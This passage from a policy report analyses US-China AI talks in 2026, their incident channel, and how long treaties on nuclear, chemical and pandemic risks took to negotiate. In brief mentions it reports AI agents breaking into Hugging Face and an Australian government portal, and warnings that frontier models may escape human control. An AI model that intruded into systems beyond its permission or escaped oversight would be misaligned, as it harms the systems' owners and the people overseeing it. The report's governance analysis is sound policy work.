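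The General Assembly has the same problem. In December 2025 it voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine countries that voted against included the United States, Russia, Britain and France, all of which have nuclear weapons.

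States that have the weapons can weaken or block rules made by consensus, and they can stay out of treaties adopted by majority vote. Staying out would do more damage with frontier AI than with landmines. A landmine ban still removes the mines of every country that joins, but a limit on frontier AI that the United States did not join would not cover most of the compute it was meant to control.

### What two cases can support

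Both outcomes fit the obvious explanation that governments accept binding rules when the duties are light and the other parties share their views, and resist rules that would limit weapons their rivals are building. But the two cases differ in subject, membership, voting rule and strictness all at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The ban on blinding lasers suggests that the voting rule matters less than the military value of what governments give up.

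The Council of Europe's success is also only partial. Its members produced a text, but two years after it opened for signature the only party was the EU, whose own law already required more. It is still unclear whether an international treaty will change what any government does about AI.

A treaty on frontier AI would face the same main difficulty as the weapons talks, because it would limit something that the United States and China both regard as strategic. Two differences could make it easier. Russia has at most a small share of the world's top-end compute, so Washington and Beijing could negotiate without giving it a veto. And AI that escaped human control would also endanger the country that built it, whereas an autonomous weapon mainly endangers the people it attacks. Neither difference would remove the American reluctance to accept binding rules. In October the United States voted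 against a call for negotiations on autonomous weapons in a committee where it had no veto, even though the resolution could not have bound it.

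## The United States and China: positions, talks and domestic obstacles

American reluctance to accept binding rules matters most in dealings with China, because an agreement between these two governments could cover about 90% of the world's top-end compute. Their talks on AI went further in 2026 than before. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. In November, according to the US Treasury secretary, their presidents agreed that a human must always take part in major military decisions. None of this is legally binding, and each government described its September commitments on AI in three sentences.

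### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on a single day in May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start them. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. There was no second round while Biden was in office.

The two countries' leaders made a little more progress in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement had no means of verification and probably changed neither country's plans, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine.

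Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the subject, partly because the American company Anthropic had just limited the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations. According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Chinese officials at first suspected hype or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American firms could build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecoms and logistics systems remained exposed. Lee thinks this gave China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

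Beijing wanted protection from American tools, while Washington wanted other countries to adopt its standards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that the two sides were discussing guardrails, but doubted that the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the plan was to put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". Both governments could still gain from talking about hacking. The summit set up boards for trade and investment and left the AI protocol under discussion. Even so, according to a commentary from Fudan University, it had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

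### Washington, September 2026

Negotiators discussed AI again during trade consultations in the days before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the visit, which lasted from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American list, a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese list.

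| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" | "AI", with no mention of a new term |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
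| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The duties match almost word for word, so officials had evidently agreed on a common text. The two governments differ openly only on the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and he wrote afterwards that Xi seemed to like the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry politely avoided adopting it, replying that it "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

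A treaty banning "superintelligence" would cover machines that do not yet exist if it used the campaigners' definition, but chatbots if it used the White House's. Negotiators would have to define the term first, and the two governments' lists contain no definition of either "SI" or "AI".

According to Xinhua's list, the two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum would be separate from the AI channel, but it could help if an AI system's actions looked like an attack by the other side's forces.

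### What the incident channel lacks

The channel is meant for incidents that neither government could easily explain to the other. If American AI agents got into a Chinese power company's network by themselves, for example, Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and might assume that Washington had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that neither side has a clear way to assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack is under way. Such a case became much less hypothetical this summer, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal.

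But neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented to AFP for the Straits Times article, asked whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Experts gave VOA different answers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would separate accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

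The two governments also have not named the people who would operate the channel or explained what happens after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes. Sisson thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. Those are different jobs, and an engineer who can read a model's logs is unlikely to have direct access to either leader. Bessent has said that warnings should be prompt, but the published texts set no deadline.

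Even a well-designed channel would depend on what each government knows, and for now companies don't have to tell them much. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The companies' agreement with the White House commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it neither requires them to notify a regulator nor sets a deadline for doing so. The administration's new "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways to report breaches and other incidents, but it is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

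The federal government would also struggle to check what companies told it. Its main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (which now has "superintelligence" in its name), has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers.

China's cyberspace regulator already demands safety tests, traceable models and safeguards against loss of control, and Chinese officials can order companies to comply without waiting for a legislature. But Lee and Hedlin count four bodies that share this oversight with other agencies, and find no central AI safety institute with its own mandate. Some of the agencies lack technical skill, and many of the most experienced specialists work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best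 models or inspect its internal records. A Chinese company might therefore report an incident to an office that does not understand it or has no authority to warn Washington.

Lee and Hedlin want Washington to make testing compulsory and set rules for outside audits, with a public agency or industry body choosing and paying the auditors. They want Beijing to divide the work clearly between its regulators and its technical institutes. Models whose weights anyone can download need particular care, because developers can no longer see how people use them. They suggest a framework from the Chinese company Z.ai and Concordia, a safety organisation, as a possible template. It sorts models into green ones that are safe to publish in full, yellow ones that need a staged or restricted release, and red ones that developers must hold back for review.

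Each government could do all of this work alone, which is the most encouraging part of the argument. Lee and Hedlin may also overstate how much the channel depends on domestic rules. A government that discovers an intrusion could use the channel to ask about it, and the other government could then question its own companies. That may be the more common use in a crisis. Reporting rules would matter most when a company knows about an incident before the victim does, as happened in Australia.

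Secrecy is harder to remove through legislation because a useful warning may reveal what a model can do or which of a country's systems are vulnerable. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful when tensions rise, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Expectations rose again before the presidents' third meeting of the year, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If their testers adopted common methods, each government would have some basis for judging the other's assurances.

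The published results were more limited. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against its safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not one specifically for AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. This meeting seems to have been the November exchange promised in September. Its results did not include a definition of an incident or a list of contacts.

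On the same day, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). One of its four points promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the declaration does not mention AI.

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA. American diplomats at the weapons conference in Geneva also said that the presidents had discussed human control, so Bessent's claim has some support, but only from other American officials. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but not its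 military use.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. A rule for "any military decisions" would cover a drone that picks its own target. His other version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", would let the drone choose its target if an officer had approved the operation. Centrum.cz also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

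In September, American diplomats had helped weaken the autonomous weapons text, which lost its provision for human review of targets, so Trump more likely accepted the looser version. The Shenzhen understanding is nominally broader than the nuclear one of 2024, but it is weaker evidence of a commitment, because in 2024 both governments put the same thing in writing.

### What each government wants

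Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. He calls it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that on 20 November he said the United States and China could establish safeguards together, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins."

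There is a serious case for the United States to put its lead in AI first. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers already use. If the United States slowed down and China secretly did not, the United States would lose that defence and find out late. The leading country can also set the terms, because other governments tend to adopt the testing methods of whoever builds the most advanced models. Chan thinks Trump has room to approve talks only because he is confident in the American lead.

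This argument supports talking from a position of strength, but it gives little reason to accept a limit. If the American lead grows, Washington needs China's agreement less, and Bessent doubts there would be any AI talks if China moved ahead. A lead also would not protect Americans from accidents in their own laboratories. Leaders of the firms expected to maintain the lead are also uneasy. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown that month, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

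Xi said in Washington that the United States and China had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in November. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

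Such statements are easy to make, and China, as the follower, has an obvious interest in persuading the leader to be cautious. Its dealings with its own companies are better evidence of its intentions. Lee and Hedlin report that the government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, which it would be unlikely to do just for show. But Lee also expects Beijing to speed up the spread of AI agents, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead. The Chinese leadership, like the American one, seems to want both to make AI safe and to win the race, and it has not said which it would give up if it had to choose.

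### Chips and copying

Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips. The best chip Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent describes as second-tier. Beijing has been slow to buy it. Lee wrote in May that China had deliberately delayed earlier purchases because its AI companies want the compute but its security officials fear dependence on American suppliers. In November Bessent reported "a paucity of orders".

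Washington is also closing loopholes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access, by which Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). An American rule tightening China's access to AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

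American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. Before Trump reached Beijing in May, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September three American security agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The alleged method is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported.

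These disputes have not stopped the talks, but they limit what the talks can achieve. Access to chips is probably the best thing Washington could offer Beijing in return for accepting limits on AI, but the offer will lose value as China learns to make its own chips, as Trump expects it to. Distillation makes American officials warier of sharing anything about how their models work, including the testing methods Bessent wanted to exchange. If they believe China keeps up by copying, they may also prefer to stop the copying and keep their lead rather than negotiate a joint limit.

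### Getting an agreement through Washington

A treaty in force by the end of 2028 would need Trump's signature, because his term runs until 20 January 2029. It would then need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, or 67 votes if all 100 senators attend. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

The Senate has used this power to reject treaties with wide support abroad. In 1999 it voted 51 to 48 against the nuclear test ban. In 2012 a convention on the rights of disabled people, modelled largely on American law, won 61 votes, five short of the number it needed. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, passed in 2010 by 71 votes to 26, but only because 13 Republicans joined the Democrats.

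A president can avoid the Senate vote by choosing another form of agreement.

| Form | Who must approve it in the United States | Binding under international law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, in the American sense | President and two thirds of the senators present | Yes | New START, 2010 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | President and a majority in each house | Yes | The interim agreement on missiles with the Soviet Union, 1972 |
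| Executive agreement | President, who must report it to Congress | Yes | The hotline between Washington and Moscow, 1963 |
| Political commitment | President | No | The Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

Only American law distinguishes binding executive agreements from treaties approved by the Senate. To China, both would be treaties. The September promises on AI look like non-binding political commitments, but Trump could turn the incident channel into an executive agreement without a vote in Congress.

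A limit on training would be harder to arrange this way. A 1961 law bars the president from committing the country to reduce or limit its armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with the authority of Congress. This could rule out an executive agreement that capped military AI. A ban on civilian training runs would also have to be legally binding on American companies. Biden used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers report large models, but banning training runs would probably require a new law. Congress would therefore probably have a say in any agreement that limited training, whatever its form.

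The Senate's consent would not guarantee that the agreement lasted, either. Trump abandoned the Iran deal in 2018, but in 2019 he also withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Senate had approved three decades earlier. He did not ask senators to vote on that withdrawal. Chinese negotiators have good reason to doubt that the United States would keep to an agreement after the president who signed it leaves office.

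Congress has shown little urgency about AI safety. The FRONTIER Act has supporters in both parties and concerns only American companies, but it has stalled. Some members want far more. Bills to ban superintelligence appeared in September, and in November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pass such a ban and pause advanced AI development, adding that "it can't wait until 2027". Other lawmakers have concentrated on measures against China. Those measures don't strictly conflict with AI safety, but a senator who has spent years warning about Beijing would find it awkward to vote for a treaty that depends on its good faith.

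Public opinion seems more favourable, although polls rarely ask about the concessions a treaty might require. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI more capable than humans. Of these, 64% thought developers should never build it or should wait until they had proved it safe and controllable, and 5% wanted it as fast as possible. The question did not mention a treaty, China or foreign inspectors. Someone could want superhuman AI held back and still refuse to let Chinese officials into an American data centre. The result is decent evidence that voters would accept restrictions, but little evidence of how they would receive a treaty.

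For now, Trump's position is a bigger obstacle than the Senate. If he changed his mind, Senate approval might be easier to get than it looks, because Republican senators seldom defy him on foreign policy and many Democrats would find it hard to oppose limits on AI that members of their own party have demanded. A Democratic president would need about as many Republican votes as Obama did in 2010, and would need them from senators more suspicious of China.

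China has fewer formal hurdles, since its legislature's Standing Committee would ratify what the party leadership had decided. But at least four agencies oversee AI, and they would have to carry out the agreement. Their overlapping powers would complicate inspections, much as they complicate the incident channel.

### The most the relationship can bear?

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their rivalry makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese specialist on China, suspects that Beijing wants delay. He thinks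 the three summits served the Communist Party's goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

Others see the talks as a start. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic aim is a conversation about how each side sees the risks and what it can do at home, which he calls "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. The working groups that came out of the Washington summit could help keep disputes from escalating, according to analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

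These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because hardly anyone on the hopeful side predicts a treaty. Lee and Hedlin, who want the channel to succeed, also expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time. The two sides disagree about whether the channel will lead to anything more.

So far the record supports McGuire. Between May and September the two governments moved from discussing guardrails to announcing, in matching language, a dialogue and a channel. They added nothing in writing between September and late November, although they could have filled in the details without a concession on chips, a vote in Congress or a limit on anyone's models. Trump says that Xi will come to Miami for the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenti i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). If the presidents leave that meeting, their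 fourth of the year, without agreeing even on who will answer calls on the channel, it will be hard to describe the channel as a first step.

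## How long comparable treaties took, and what a crisis changed

Governments that want a treaty on frontier AI in force by the end of 2028 have about 25 months to negotiate, sign and ratify it. The best-known treaties on dangerous technologies all took longer, and some attempts failed. But governments can move fast after a shock. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, a treaty on reporting such accidents was in force by the end of October. Some researchers think an AI disaster could lead to binding rules on AI.

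### Seven attempts and their dates

The table shows the time from the first formal proposal by a government or international body to the agreement's entry into force. The two ozone treaties count as one attempt because the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (not the one on the law of treaties) was a framework convention, and its Montreal Protocol set the limits.

| Attempt | First proposal | Final text | Entry into force | Years | Main powers |
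|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | June 1946 | None | Never | None | Soviet Union refused |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3.6 | United States and Soviet Union at the start, China in 1984 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 11.4 | United States and Soviet Union at the start, China in 1992 |
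| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | December 1971 | March 1975 | 6.6 | United States and Soviet Union at the start, China in 1984 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1972 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 25.1 | United States and China at the start, Russia later that year |
| Ozone convention and protocol | May 1981 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 7.6 | United States and Soviet Union at the start, China in 1991 |
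| WHO pandemic agreement | March 2021 | May 2025, without its annex | Not in force | 5.7 so far | United States left the talks |

The five treaties that entered into force took between 3.6 and 25.1 years, with a median of 7.6. Leaving out the two that have not makes the process look faster than it is. With all seven included, the median is between 7.6 and 11.4 years, depending on when, or whether, the pandemic agreement takes effect.

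On 21 September 2026, Norway, Finland and their partners asked UN members to explore an international institution for AI. Counting from that request, the institution would exist in May 2030 at the IAEA's pace and in the spring of 2034 at the median pace.

The start dates are partly a matter of judgement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 11.4 years to enter into force from Ireland's first proposal at the UN, but only 4.6 from the first full American draft. Counting every treaty from its first full draft would bring the median below six years. The time between final text and entry into force is less open to argument. It ranged from nine months for the IAEA Statute to more than four and a half years for the Chemical Weapons Convention, with a median of 21 months. At the median pace, the text would have to be finished by the end of March 2027 for a treaty to be in force by the end of 2028. Even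 if governments ratified as quickly as they did for the IAEA, the deadline for the text would be the end of March 2028.

These seven famous cases were chosen by hand, so they cannot show how likely an AI treaty is to succeed. Many proposed treaties die early and nobody lists them. The durations also do not show how fast governments could have moved, because diplomats without a deadline tend to use the time they have. The sample leaves out agreements between two countries, which may be the better comparison for a deal between Washington and Beijing. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia took 22 months from the opening of talks in April 2009 to entry into force in February 2011. An AI treaty that took as long could be in force before the end of 2028, but New START's negotiators could build on the original START treaty, which had taken more than twelve years.

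Of the five completed agreements in the table, Beijing was a founding party only to the slowest, the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is partly because the People's Republic had no seat at the UN until 1971. Still, the record is discouraging, because a limit on frontier AI would have to bring in both the United States and China, and none of the quicker treaties had to.

### A plan that failed and an agency that shrank

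The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for a global regulator with the power to forbid activities. It came out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American study that proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report called for the authority to do leading nuclear research itself, because a body that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise new threats. The same reasoning supports giving AI safety institutes strong research staff.

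The study left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan for President Truman, insisted on adding them. He wanted violators to face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

Baruch put the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival proposal five days later. On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A New York Herald Tribune report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes Gromyko again objecting to the loss of the veto. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the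 Security Council.

Soviet documents published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that a compromise on the veto would not have saved the plan. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, publicly attacked it as a device for keeping the American monopoly. In November 1946 he got Stalin's approval for a Soviet proposal that included permanent international control and special inspection bodies. The two sides' proposals were getting closer, but Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either.

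Ten of the twelve governments on the commission had agreed within seven months. The difficulty was the Soviet Union's refusal to accept rules that would keep it behind in developing the bomb, rather than the speed of drafting. China is now in a similar position on AI, but one difference favours a deal. Chinese officials have at least begun to say that AI might act by itself, a worry Stalin did not have about his own bomb.

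MIRI's later draft, with its American and Chinese vetoes, avoids Baruch's quarrel but gives up the certain punishment that he thought essential.

The IAEA succeeded partly because its founders gave up most of what they had wanted. President Eisenhower proposed the agency at the UN in December 1953. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, its chief purpose was to reverse the arms race by drawing down American and Soviet stocks of nuclear material until neither country had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. By 1957, none of Eisenhower's four main aims was likely to be achieved soon.

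The rest was much easier to agree on. Eight governments began drafting in Washington in 1955, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined them in early 1956, according to ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. Eighty-one nations unanimously approved the IAEA's statute that October, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016). The agency could not inspect all the nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons until the 1970s, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required those that had joined it to accept such inspections.

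An "IAEA for AI" could follow the same course, starting with a few governments and a modest statute. It would do little about a superintelligence built in 2028, because its inspections would come too late. But it would give governments an existing body to act through if an accident changed their minds, as the IAEA did after Chernobyl in 1986.

### Six months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident two days later, after Swedish monitors detected the fallout. The IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Three states consented to be bound that day, enough for it to enter into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It now has 136 parties, including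 four international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

The treaty was agreed quickly largely because it requires little of governments. The main duty in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies only to accidents that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The government concerned must "forthwith" tell the states at risk and the IAEA what happened, when and where, then pass on any other relevant information it has, such as the likely cause and the weather forecast. Reporting other nuclear accidents is optional. The convention doesn't tell countries how to build or run reactors, and it includes no inspections or fines.

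The IAEA already existed and could do the administrative work. It passes on warnings and keeps a list of contacts who must be reachable at all hours. In 1985 it had also published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents, which gave the drafters a starting point.

Joining the convention placed little burden on a state. It could consent by signing, without ratification, or apply the convention provisionally. It could opt out of compulsory arbitration and the International Court of Justice, and leave on a year's notice. Every government with neighbours could also imagine needing a warning from them.

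Safety rules for the reactors themselves took much longer than the duty to warn, which came within six months of Chernobyl. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* reports that governments completed the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994 and that it entered into force in 1996, ten years after the accident. Its safety obligations are mild, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

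Smaller incidents stayed outside the notification convention, although *Chernobyl*, a legal analysis in the Michigan Journal of International Law, recommended amending it to cover them. Governments instead used a voluntary seven-level severity scale, which the IAEA introduced in 1990. By the end of that year, 25 states were using it and had agreed to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours. An AI version of the convention would need to decide early whether to cover smaller incidents, since the 2026 incidents caused limited harm and were useful mainly as warnings.

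An AI version would also have a difficulty that the nuclear one did not. Other countries can detect radioactive fallout, as they did after Chernobyl, so a government gains little by hiding an accident. An AI agent can enter a foreign system without its owner noticing, as happened in Australia, so governments would depend on companies to report incidents before they could warn one another.

### Shocks that did more, and less

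The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a more encouraging precedent for supporters of an AI treaty, because it led rivals to limit weapons development. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963. That August they signed a ban on most nuclear tests, which took effect in October. Diplomats had been negotiating about tests since 1958, so the crisis helped them finish talks they had already begun. The ban left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, and both countries kept testing underground for decades.

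Covid-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, and estimates of total excess deaths go as high as 36 million, but governments still have no pandemic treaty in force. More than 20 heads of government called for one in March 2021, and members of the World Health Organization adopted the text on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. They reached agreement by postponing the hardest part.

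That part is an annex on sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and on who gets the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Wealthy countries want data to move quickly so companies can develop products. Poorer countries, which remember waiting for vaccines, want firm guarantees before they share anything. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that an eighth round of talks in September made little progress. The headline is wrong to say the treaty is signed, because no country can sign or ratify it until the annex is finished, as the WHO (2026) explained in May, when members gave themselves more time. They are now aiming for May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

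A duty to share information was easy to accept in 1986 and is very hard to accept now, probably because the information now has commercial value. News of a reactor leak has none, but the genome of a new virus can be the basis of a profitable vaccine. An AI incident report falls in between. News that an agent broke into a hospital is like news of a leak, but an account of how it got in might help a competitor or an attacker. A notification treaty for AI would therefore be easier to agree on if it covered only what happened, when and to whom.

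The pandemic talks also resemble the UN's discussions of AI, where developing countries want access to the technology before they accept limits on it. Governments could adopt an AI framework convention and postpone the dispute over access, but the annex shows that a postponed part can delay the rest of the treaty.

### The case for having a treaty ready

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument that a crisis could make progress on AI governance possible. Like Anton Leicht, they think the major powers currently have no incentive to accept binding limits. They argue that a visible disaster could briefly change this, because leaders would face worse consequences for doing nothing and officials who normally block agreements would lose some of their power. They do not want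 a crisis, and they call their approach second-best.

One study compares three past crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, all the major economies were in trouble at once, experts understood how the damage spread, and central banks and the G20 already existed. Governments responded with new capital rules for banks and a stronger international board to monitor the financial system. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reformed how it handles cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no organisation had the authority to act. During the Covid-19 pandemic, disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and a weak WHO prevented a joint response.

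From this they conclude that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers alike, people trust the relevant experts, and an organisation is already in place. Their recommendations follow from these conditions:

- Governments should draft treaties in advance, in modules that they can fit to whatever happens, with agreed "red lines" that trigger action. The United States had a draft amendment on cutting hydrofluorocarbons, a family of potent greenhouse gases, ready years before countries agreed to it at Kigali in 2016.
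- AI safety institutes should have formal duties and money for crisis response, and their international network should host rapid-response teams.
- Each government should define emergency powers beforehand, with clear triggers and judicial limits.
- Developers should build ways to halt their systems quickly, and should set up emergency lines to governments.
- Officials need back-channels, joint exercises and a way to agree in public on what caused an incident.

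Most of these measures would be useful even without a treaty, and governments can carry them out at home or with allies. The evidence for the larger claim, that a crisis could lead to rapid and binding international change, is weaker. None of the three main cases produced a new binding treaty quickly. The rules that followed the financial crisis were standards that each country put into its own law, and the pandemic agreement is still unfinished. Wilkinson and colleagues mention Chernobyl but do not study it in detail. It fits their argument better than any of the three, because an organisation and draft guidelines were ready and governments used both.

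Chernobyl also casts doubt on one of their conditions. The harm was very uneven and everyone knew which country was responsible, yet governments agreed within five months. Light duties and Soviet cooperation helped. Soviet experts gave what Fischer describes as open reports on the accident at an IAEA meeting that year. In an AI crisis, how the system's country of origin behaves may matter more than whether everyone suffered equally.

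Campaigners for a ban have a more basic objection to relying on a crisis. If the first real disaster were a superintelligence that nobody could control, there would be no negotiations afterwards. The argument for preparation holds only if smaller disasters come first and governments treat them as warnings.

### What governments did after the 2026 incidents

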